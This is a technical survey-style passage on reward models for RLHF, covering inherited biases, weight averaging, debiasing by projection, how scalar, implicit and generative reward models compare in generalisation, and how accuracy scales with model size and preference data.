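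Weight averaging helps because it suppresses features that only some of the runs learned. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a run learns a feature with probability p, the feature counts in proportion to p in a large ensemble but to p² in a large weight average. A feature learned in 90% of runs outweighs one learned in 10% by 9 to 1 in the ensemble and by 81 to 1 in the weight average. Weight averaging therefore filters out mistakes that come from memorising a few bad labels. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than the ensemble.

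But a bias that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the average probably will too. WARM also cannot combine reward models that were pretrained separately, the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It is therefore a low-compute remedy for errors that arise during fine-tuning, but it works poorly on inherited errors.

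### Can one keep the knowledge without the preferences?

Starting from random weights would remove the inherited preferences, but also the knowledge of language and facts that makes pretrained weights useful. Both are stored in the same weights, and training on human comparisons corrects only the preferences those comparisons cover. The practical problem is therefore how to find and reduce the inherited preferences.

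A reward model's inherited preferences matter more when the policy comes from the same model family. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β is proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r/β), so a preference can enter through both the starting policy ρ and the reward r. Suppose the starting policy is twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and a reward model from the same family scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy is about 5.4 times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love". If the reward model instead scored "Love" 0.1 higher, this ratio would be about 0.7. Matching the reward model to the policy may make training work better, but it can also reinforce the preferences they share.

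Besides collecting more comparisons, engineers can try to remove a known bias from a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction in the final representation that corresponds to a bias. For length, they subtract the average representation of short correct answers from that of long correct answers and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. They then remove this direction from every representation h:

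$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

With a linear head, removing a direction p from the representation h to get h′ has the same effect as removing p from the head's weights w, because w · h′ = (w − (w · p)p) · h. For example, suppose w = (0.5, −0.2) and the first number in h tracks length. Responses with representations (2, 1) and (1, 2) get rewards of 0.8 and 0.1. Without the first number, they get −0.2 and −0.4, so the first response's lead shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2.

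In best-of-n tests on general prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and towards answers in certain positions. It did not work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

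*BiasReducer* (2026) also edits reward models to reduce their biases. Across five reward models, one version raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

Fein and colleagues did not try to remove a preference for agency or communion. This might be difficult, because a reward model needs to represent freedom and love to judge answers about them. An engineer also has to know about a bias before collecting examples of it. Engineers can look for inherited preferences by training reward models from two families on the same comparisons and examining the responses they rank differently, though some of those differences will come from chance or from one model having more knowledge than the other.

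## Do scalar reward models generalise better or worse than the alternatives?

Scalar reward models usually generalise better than implicit ones, especially when familiar ideas are worded differently. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, tend to beat scalar ones on unfamiliar reasoning problems, particularly in maths. But they take far more compute to run, and a scalar model trained on much more data can nearly match them.

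All three types can start from the same language model. An implicit reward model needs no new head, because it computes the reward from the probability of the response.

### The reward inside a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to read a reward off a policy. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and rearranging gives

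$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As before, ρ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels out. DPO therefore ignores it and trains the policy π directly on the comparisons:

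$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1. To predict a preference with probability 0.82, the two implicit rewards must differ by 1.5, so the two log ratios must differ by 15. This takes only small changes to each token's probability. If both responses are 150 tokens long, the log ratios differ by about 15 once each token of the preferred one is 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one is 5% less likely.

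Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. So in principle an implicit reward model can express any ranking that a scalar one can. If one generalises better, it must be because the two learn different things from limited data.

### Implicit rewards lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both types from the same three chat models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on that dataset and five others.

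On familiar data, the scalar and implicit reward models were equally good, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the scalar model was ahead in more than 90%. Across all the unfamiliar settings tested, the implicit model lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the source of the responses changed.

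The difference also affected the policies trained with these reward models. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a reward model labelled the policy's new responses. On a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from a scalar reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward model.

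### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to the exact tokens in a response. Their argument is easiest to follow when each answer is one word and the backbone is frozen.

Suppose people prefer the answer "Yes" to "No". Training a scalar reward model on this comparison moves the head's weights towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No". If the backbone represents "Sure" much like "Yes", the reward for "Sure" rises too.

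An implicit reward model uses the language model's output layer, which has separate weights for each token. Training on a comparison between "Yes" and "No" changes only those two tokens' weights. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" may also shift, because probabilities must add up to 1, but they shift by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the model doesn't learn which of them is better.

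Razin and colleagues proved that in this setting an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% (counting ties as half right) no matter how long it trains. A scalar model can rank the same tokens correctly if the backbone's representations separate good answers from bad ones.

The effect can even reverse with longer responses. Making the preferred response more likely lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same places, and those words often appear in paraphrases of the same answer.

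The researchers tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained reward models from four small language models to prefer agreement. They also updated the backbones, so the test did not depend on the proof's simplifying assumption that the backbones stay fixed.

| Responses | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
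| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to make the original sentences more likely, and ranked paraphrases of agreement below paraphrases of disagreement.

This task is artificial, since there were only eight responses to learn from. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ordinary chat data with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Scalar models again did better when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and they also did better on the original test set. But when tested on maths or code instead of chat, the implicit models did as well or better.

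That last result seems to conflict with the findings of Lin and colleagues, whose scalar models performed best on nearly every unfamiliar dataset. The datasets may explain the difference, because theirs all contained chat, web answers or summaries, where much of the variation is in style and wording. Moving to maths or code changes the subject matter, and a representation that places paraphrases close together helps less with that change.

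### Does an implicit reward model have to learn to write good answers?

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to generate them. This contradicts a common explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which is that the same network has to do both and generating is often harder. An implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is ten times β, this factor is about 22,000. A language model that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly could therefore learn to score all responses this accurately and still have only a 1 in 45 million chance of answering correctly.

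An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the scalar model's 98.0%, but it never generated a correct route.

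*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* nevertheless argues that the gap between judging responses and writing them explains why a separate reward model helps. This benefit is puzzling because a reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling more responses from the policy adds none. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution each time.

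In practice they do not. The paper trained Pythia language models on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, always with the DPO loss. In the online version, a scalar reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
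|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model had seen only the comparisons that DPO used, yet it improved the policy by another 4.5 to 9.6 points.

The proposed explanation is that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, and a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them. The comparisons are therefore enough to learn the judging rule. The reward model adds no information, but it restricts reinforcement learning to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

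If this is right, the benefit should vanish when judging is no simpler than writing. The paper tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other case, the reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, so judging well would require knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training did not help in this case.

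The proof by Razin and colleagues does not refute this argument, because it shows that an implicit reward model can judge responses without being able to write them, but not that it learns to do so from equally few comparisons. The results for two-word summaries favour the simplicity explanation, because a dependence on exact tokens should hurt short answers too. But GPT-4o wrote those summaries and may have reused the same words so often that wording hardly mattered.

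### How written judgements work

A generative reward model receives the prompt and usually two or more responses. It writes an analysis, then either chooses a response or scores each one. In one design, it lists criteria for a good answer, assesses every response against them, and gives each a score from 0 to 10.

Writing gives a generative reward model more computation than a scalar one. A scalar model passes each response through its layers once and has to produce its score at the last token. A generative model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, and can build on what it has already written. Given a maths problem, it can redo the calculation and compare its result with the one in the response.

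Developers now often train these models with reinforcement learning. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the human label, 0 for a wrong verdict and −1 for text in the wrong format. It writes several analyses of the same comparison, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. If six of eight verdicts are right and two are wrong, the average reward is 0.75. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.58 for each right verdict and −1.73 for each wrong one.

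This method rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained their model to compare two of its own analyses and prefer the one that led to the correct verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 73.5% to 75.2%.

Generative reward models need more computation per judgement than scalar ones. A scalar model processes all the tokens of a response in parallel, while a generative one produces its analysis one token at a time, often hundreds of tokens for each comparison. ReflectRM's full procedure generates eight analyses, then seven comparisons between the most confident analysis and the others. If each of these 15 texts reached the 1,024-token limit used in training, one judgement would take about 15,000 tokens. Compared with a single analysis, the full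 procedure improved accuracy by 1.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

When a model judges responses side by side, its verdict may also depend on which response comes first, a bias that ordinary scalar models cannot have. Qin and colleagues reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

### Scalar heads and written judgements on the same backbone

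In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, on the same 43,000 prompts with ranked responses. They also tested a hybrid called LatentRM, and the chat model itself as a judge without further training.

The two unfamiliar benchmarks were RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. RM-Bench has pairs of responses that differ subtly in content and have distracting differences in style. PPE Correctness has right and wrong answers to hard questions. The first row of the table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the true ranking, and the others give accuracy in per cent.

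| Test | Scalar | Written, untrained | Written, trained | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
| RM-Bench, average | 75.7 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 71.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| PPE Correctness, average | 65.8 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 72.1 |
| PPE Correctness, maths | 76.1 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| PPE Correctness, coding | 59.5 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 61.6 |
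| PPE Correctness, following instructions | 64.1 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 55.4 |

The scalar model was better on familiar data. On RM-Bench the trained written judge led by 5.6 points, but by only about 1 point when the maths questions were excluded. On PPE Correctness the judge was again much better at maths but worse at coding and following instructions, so the scalar model scored slightly higher overall.

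The untrained judge beat the scalar model by 13.9 points on RM-Bench maths, so much of the generative advantage comes from an ability the backbone already had. A scalar head, which scores one response in a single pass, does not use that ability well.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The scalar model scored each response alone, while the written judge received all of them together, which may help it detect differences. Lee and colleagues also ran each method only once, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

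Wu and colleagues' model reads two responses and either answers "A" or "B" immediately or writes out its reasoning first. Both modes use the same input and the same weights. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 77.6% for immediate answers and 84.2% for reasoned ones. This is good evidence that reasoning helps, but not quite a test of scalar heads, because the immediate answer comes from the probabilities of the two letters.

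### Combining reasoning with a quick score

If reasoning helps mainly on hard comparisons, a model can save computation by reasoning only on those. Wu and colleagues' model first answers "A" or "B", then checks for a small gap between the probabilities of the two letters and for too much probability on irrelevant tokens. If both signs of uncertainty are present, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers written reasoning.

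The combined version scored 84.3%, about the same as reasoning every time, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. It used 39% fewer on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark of objective correctness, where the model's confidence was rarely high enough to skip the reasoning.

LatentRM reasons every time but replaces the written score with a scalar one. One copy of the language model writes an analysis z of the responses x. A second copy, with a scalar head, reads both and computes a reward for each response. Training maximises

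$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

where y is the correct ranking and p is its probability under the scalar rewards. With two responses, p is the Bradley–Terry probability. The scalar copy learns in the usual way. The writing copy earns a higher reward for analyses that help the scalar copy predict the ranking. An analysis that leads to a probability of 0.9 for the correct ranking earns log 0.9, or −0.11, and one that leads to 0.6 earns −0.51, so training reinforces the first.

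Adding a scalar head to the written analysis helped more than LatentRM's training objective did. A similar hybrid, in which the copy of the model that writes the analysis was rewarded based on its own written scores, reached 81.7% on RM-Bench and 71.9% on PPE Correctness, close to LatentRM's 82.8% and 72.1%. Lee and colleagues also gave a scalar head the same text that the generative model had as input when it wrote its scores. During training on the same data, the head's rankings were much more accurate than the written scores. A scalar output is therefore not a weakness in itself, and the ordinary scalar model probably struggles with maths because its input includes no written reasoning.

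Lee and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model for 100 steps and had a larger Qwen model compare the results, correcting for length. LatentRM's policy had a win rate of 56.9% against the starting policy and 58.5% against the scalar model's policy. By this measure, training on the scalar reward did not improve the policy. LatentRM's win rates against the policies trained on the generative model (51.5%) and the other hybrid (52.0%) are close enough to 50% to be chance, since each figure is based on about 1,000 comparisons.

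Written output can also help when it contains no reasoning. Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a model to rewrite rejected responses as preferred ones and to copy preferred ones unchanged. During policy training, tokens get a positive reward until the response first differs from the model's rewrite, and later mismatches get a negative one.

The new reward was compared with an ordinary scalar reward model on dialogue summaries. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, choosing the longer summary 61% of the time, and also judged the results. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy trained on the scalar reward wrote summaries about 15 tokens longer than the starting policy's and beat that policy 61% of the time. Training on the new reward changed the length by only about 2 tokens, and the resulting policy won 83% of the time. The new reward also scores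 every token instead of the whole response, but a version that added the token scores into one number still won 80% of the time.

### Can more data make up for the lack of reasoning?

Published leaderboards mix the effect of a reward model's type of output with the effects of its backbone and training data. Results for Qwen3 models help separate these effects a little.

| Reward model | Output | Training data | RM-Bench |
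|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Scalar | 43,000 prompts | 75.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Written | 43,000 prompts | 81.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | Scalar | 20 million annotations | 81.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Written | 20,000 examples | 84.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 20 million annotations | 82.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Written | 20,000 examples | 88.2 |

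At 4 billion parameters, changing the data and recipe raised the scalar model's score by 5.9 points, slightly more than changing the output did. The first two models use a later release of Qwen3 4B than the others, so the comparison is not exact.

Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 83.2. Wu and colleagues' model, which writes out its reasoning, scored 84.2 with about a thousandth as many training examples, an advantage when labels are scarce. A developer who already has millions of comparisons, or has to score millions of responses, has less reason to use written reasoning. None of these studies trained both types of model on the larger dataset, so they do not show whether reasoning would still help with that much data.

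### Unfamiliar preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best response depends on what the user wants, whereas most benchmarks assume that one response is better for everyone. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the best one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, more casual one. Each prompt comes in three wordings.

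The table shows how often a model ranked the right response above one of the others, how often it ranked that response first of four, and how often it gave the same ranking for all three wordings.

| Model | How it judges | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar head | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Writes a ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
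| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Writes a ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | Writes a score for each response | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The scalar model was as accurate as a chat model about 30 times its size that gave its judgements in writing, and it was much steadier. But the chat models had no special training as reward models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of output type, training data and backbone. Language models also wrote all the prompts and responses, so these may not reflect what real users want.

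Even with the same backbone, accuracy varied widely with how the judge gave its verdict. The Qwen2.5 7B chat model got 66.8% of pairs right when its score came from the probability of particular tokens, 58.2% when it wrote a ranking, and 43.8% when it wrote a separate score for each response. The last figure is below chance, probably because written scores often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as wrong. Poor results from a judge that writes its verdict can therefore reflect the scoring method more than poor judgement.

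Zhou and Li also tested a scalar and an implicit reward model from the Tulu 3 8B family. The scalar one got 62.7% of pairs right and the implicit one 55.4%, a bigger gap than Lin and colleagues found on average.

Scalar models still lose a lot of accuracy when they move between datasets meant to measure the same thing. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in weak-to-strong training, where a small model's labels train a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising future AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained scalar reward models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on human or AI preferences, used them to label new comparisons, and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on those labels.

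On familiar data, the larger models came within 1.0 point of the accuracy they could have reached with the original labels. On other datasets that covered the same quality, such as helpfulness, they fell 6.4 points short. Only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. The rest came from the change of dataset and remained when the larger models were trained on the original labels.

Part of this loss can be avoided while keeping the scalar head. Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving the backbone's representations away from those of the pretrained model, which has much the same purpose as the text loss of Yang and colleagues. For one Llama reward model trained on weak labels from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the penalty increased its lead over its small teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The penalty did not always work. Even with it, a Qwen reward model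 trained on the same dataset scored 2.6 points below its teacher on the Anthropic data.

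## How does accuracy change with model size and amount of preference data?

Larger reward models and larger preference datasets usually give higher accuracy, often by 0.5 to 2 points per doubling. But a reward model with 8 billion parameters can beat one with 70 billion if the smaller model has a better backbone and cleaner labels. All the language reward models in these measurements started from pretrained weights, so the gain from size includes any advantage the larger models got from pretraining.

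### The early measurements

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the parameters raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. If these are percentage points, gaining five points would take about 7 times as many parameters or 23 times as many comparisons.

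Larger models were also more sensitive to small changes. When a person had made a minimal edit to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time. Human judges preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared reward models with language models trained only to imitate the better response in each pair. The reward models were much more accurate on data where quality was a matter of degree, such as 64,000 pairs of summaries, and their lead tended to grow with model size. When one response was right and the other wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests, the two methods improved with size at about the same rate.

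*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same seven sizes. On comparisons of helpfulness, accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the parameters adds about 0.5 points and doubling the data about 1 point. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 71.5% for the largest model and 65.7% for the smallest, which has only one four-thousandth as many parameters.

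For *Llama 2*, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on a set of comparisons that grew every week. Larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when data collection ended.

### Is it better to double the model or the data?

These studies disagree about whether accuracy gains more from doubling the model size or doubling the data. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the parameters helped as much as tripling the data. In Anthropic's formula, doubling the data helps as much as multiplying the parameters by 4.4, whatever the base of its logarithms.

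Part of the difference may come from the summaries. When Anthropic's researchers trained models on the same summarisation data, accuracy changed fairly sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters rather than rising smoothly with size, perhaps because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. That range is in the middle of the sizes that Stiennon and colleagues tested, so their average slope may include a jump that would not appear with other data. Anthropic had also trained its models on public comparisons first, which could have changed both slopes.

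There is therefore no general rule for how many extra labels match the gain from a larger model. A developer can estimate the value of more labels by training models on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones and comparing their accuracy. If training makes a single pass over the data, one run is enough for a rough estimate, because the model's accuracy halfway through is roughly what half the labels would have achieved.

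Larger reward models can also be less sensitive to the mix of training data. When Anthropic's researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

### How label noise limits accuracy

Accuracy cannot keep rising by a fixed amount per doubling, because people's choices are partly unpredictable. Suppose each person picks the worse of two responses with probability ε, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree with probability

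$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

The researchers in the summarisation study agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives an error rate of ε ≈ 0.16 for each person. A reward model that always identified the better summary would match any one person's choices 84% of the time. Under this model of human error, a reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the agreement rate between two people, because both people's mistakes lower that rate.

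Noise also makes improvements look smaller. If a reward model identifies the truly better response with probability a, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

With ε at 0.16, increasing a from 80% to 90% raises measured accuracy only from 70.4% to 77.2%. Two datasets with different amounts of noise can therefore give different slopes even if the reward models improve equally.

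Real disagreements are concentrated on close comparisons. The accuracy of Meta's two reward models for *Llama 2* depended heavily on how much better labellers had rated the preferred response:

| Labeller's judgement | Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | Safety model, safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
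| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

A test with more close pairs would lower these models' average accuracy even if the models stayed the same. This matters when developers collect new comparisons from an improving policy. Anthropic's researchers found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both responses had high scores. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them.

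A reward model can predict labellers' choices better than another person can. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, while the largest reward model's accuracy is about 72% by the formula above. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so the model could learn their particular tastes. The researchers also left out the weakest preferences, which may have made the test easier.

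Labellers may sometimes be unable to see an improvement. When Askell and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare chat models of different sizes, the models' ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers blamed the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly, and did not think the two largest models were equally capable. If labellers cannot tell two responses apart, collecting more of their labels will not teach a reward model the difference.

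### Fifteen million votes

For *WorldPM* (2025), researchers at Alibaba and Fudan University collected about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict which of two answers had more net votes. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets to see whether it followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor.

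The result depended on the kind of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain well-written responses with a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or an answer to the wrong question. The loss fell as a power law at all three sizes.
- **Objective tests** have checkable answers, in areas such as maths, code and science. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones. Only the largest improved on all six.
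- **Subjective tests** record what people or GPT-4 preferred. The loss soon stopped falling or even rose, and the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters did about equally well.

The researchers attribute the last result mainly to style. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same and accuracy on the second slowly rose. Larger models and more data made the rewards less dependent on length and formatting. But crowdworkers and GPT-4 often favoured long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model could get better at judging content and still score lower.

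To test this, the researchers predicted each choice from a weighted sum of the differences in reward, length, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. With the style differences included, the largest model beat the middle one on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's choices, where it did slightly worse. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed detailed guidelines, the adjustment hardly changed the results.

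Style does not explain everything, because more training data still did not help on these tests after the adjustment. The weighted sum also rescales each model's rewards, which should correct simple overconfidence. Any overconfidence that remains could raise the loss, since a model that gives a wrong choice a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.9 for a probability of 0.6. The researchers leave the question open but suspect that forum voters and the people who labelled the tests also differ in how they value things other than style.

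The best amount of data also depended on the judge. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge tends to favour long answers, the largest reward model did best after only 600,000 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million comparisons.

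### Human preferences improve less than knowledge

The same researchers also trained ordinary reward models on three public datasets, without the Stack Exchange stage. This allows a rare comparison across two model sizes and three amounts of data. The table shows scores in per cent, adjusted for style.

| Test | 7 billion parameters: 7,000 / 100,000 / 800,000 comparisons | 72 billion parameters: 7,000 / 100,000 / 800,000 comparisons |
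|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between chatbots | 63.3 / 63.2 / 66.2 | 64.8 / 65.1 / 68.1 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 / 65.6 / 68.0 | 70.2 / 72.4 / 79.0 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 70.7 / 72.1 / 76.6 | 72.8 / 73.7 / 87.8 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7 / 69.7 / 62.9 | 69.4 / 69.6 / 60.5 |

Making the model ten times larger raised accuracy on human preferences by only 1.4 to 2 points, or about half a point per doubling. On knowledge questions it added 7 to 11 points. The difference makes sense if a larger backbone mostly contributes knowledge, which helps much more when one answer is wrong than when both are acceptable.

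Harmlessness scores fell by 9 or 10 points between the smallest dataset and the largest. The three datasets come from different sources, so the drop is probably due to the content of the comparisons rather than their number. Developers who add data usually change the mixture too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### Clean labels for small models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, concentrated on the quality of the labels. They gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million, in three steps:

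1. People checked a small set of comparisons. They could use search engines, run code and consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model and looked for its mistakes on the human-checked set. For each mistake they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked comparisons, which language models then labelled with human-checked examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about 1 million comparisons.
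3. The best reward model screened the rest. If it agreed with the existing label, the label could stay. Otherwise language models decided.

In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model, but adding checked ones steadily raised accuracy. With about 290,000 checked comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

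The average score also depended on how people checked the labels. It rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer would need, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

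Many of the rejected labels were the wrong way round rather than random noise. The researchers reversed labels from the discarded 14 million comparisons and added those that now agreed with human judgement. This raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

*WorldPM* did benefit from millions of unchecked votes, so checking is not always necessary. Its comparisons came from a single forum and recorded people's votes, whereas the 12 million comparisons in the Skywork test came from many sources, and most of their labels did not come from people. The harm probably comes from inconsistent or wrong labels rather than the lack of a checking step.

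The finished Skywork models all used the same 26 million comparisons, which makes the effect of size easier to see:

| Starting model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences between chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 61.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 75.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.6 |
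| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 84.1 | 77.3 |

Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy on human preferences rose by about 1.4 points with each doubling of model size, not far from the rate for summaries in 2020. Style also misled the larger models less often. All four models scored between 90% and 93% on the easy part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the more elaborate style. On the hard part, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, scores rose with model size from 54.8% to 70.1%.

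### Why the largest model does not always win

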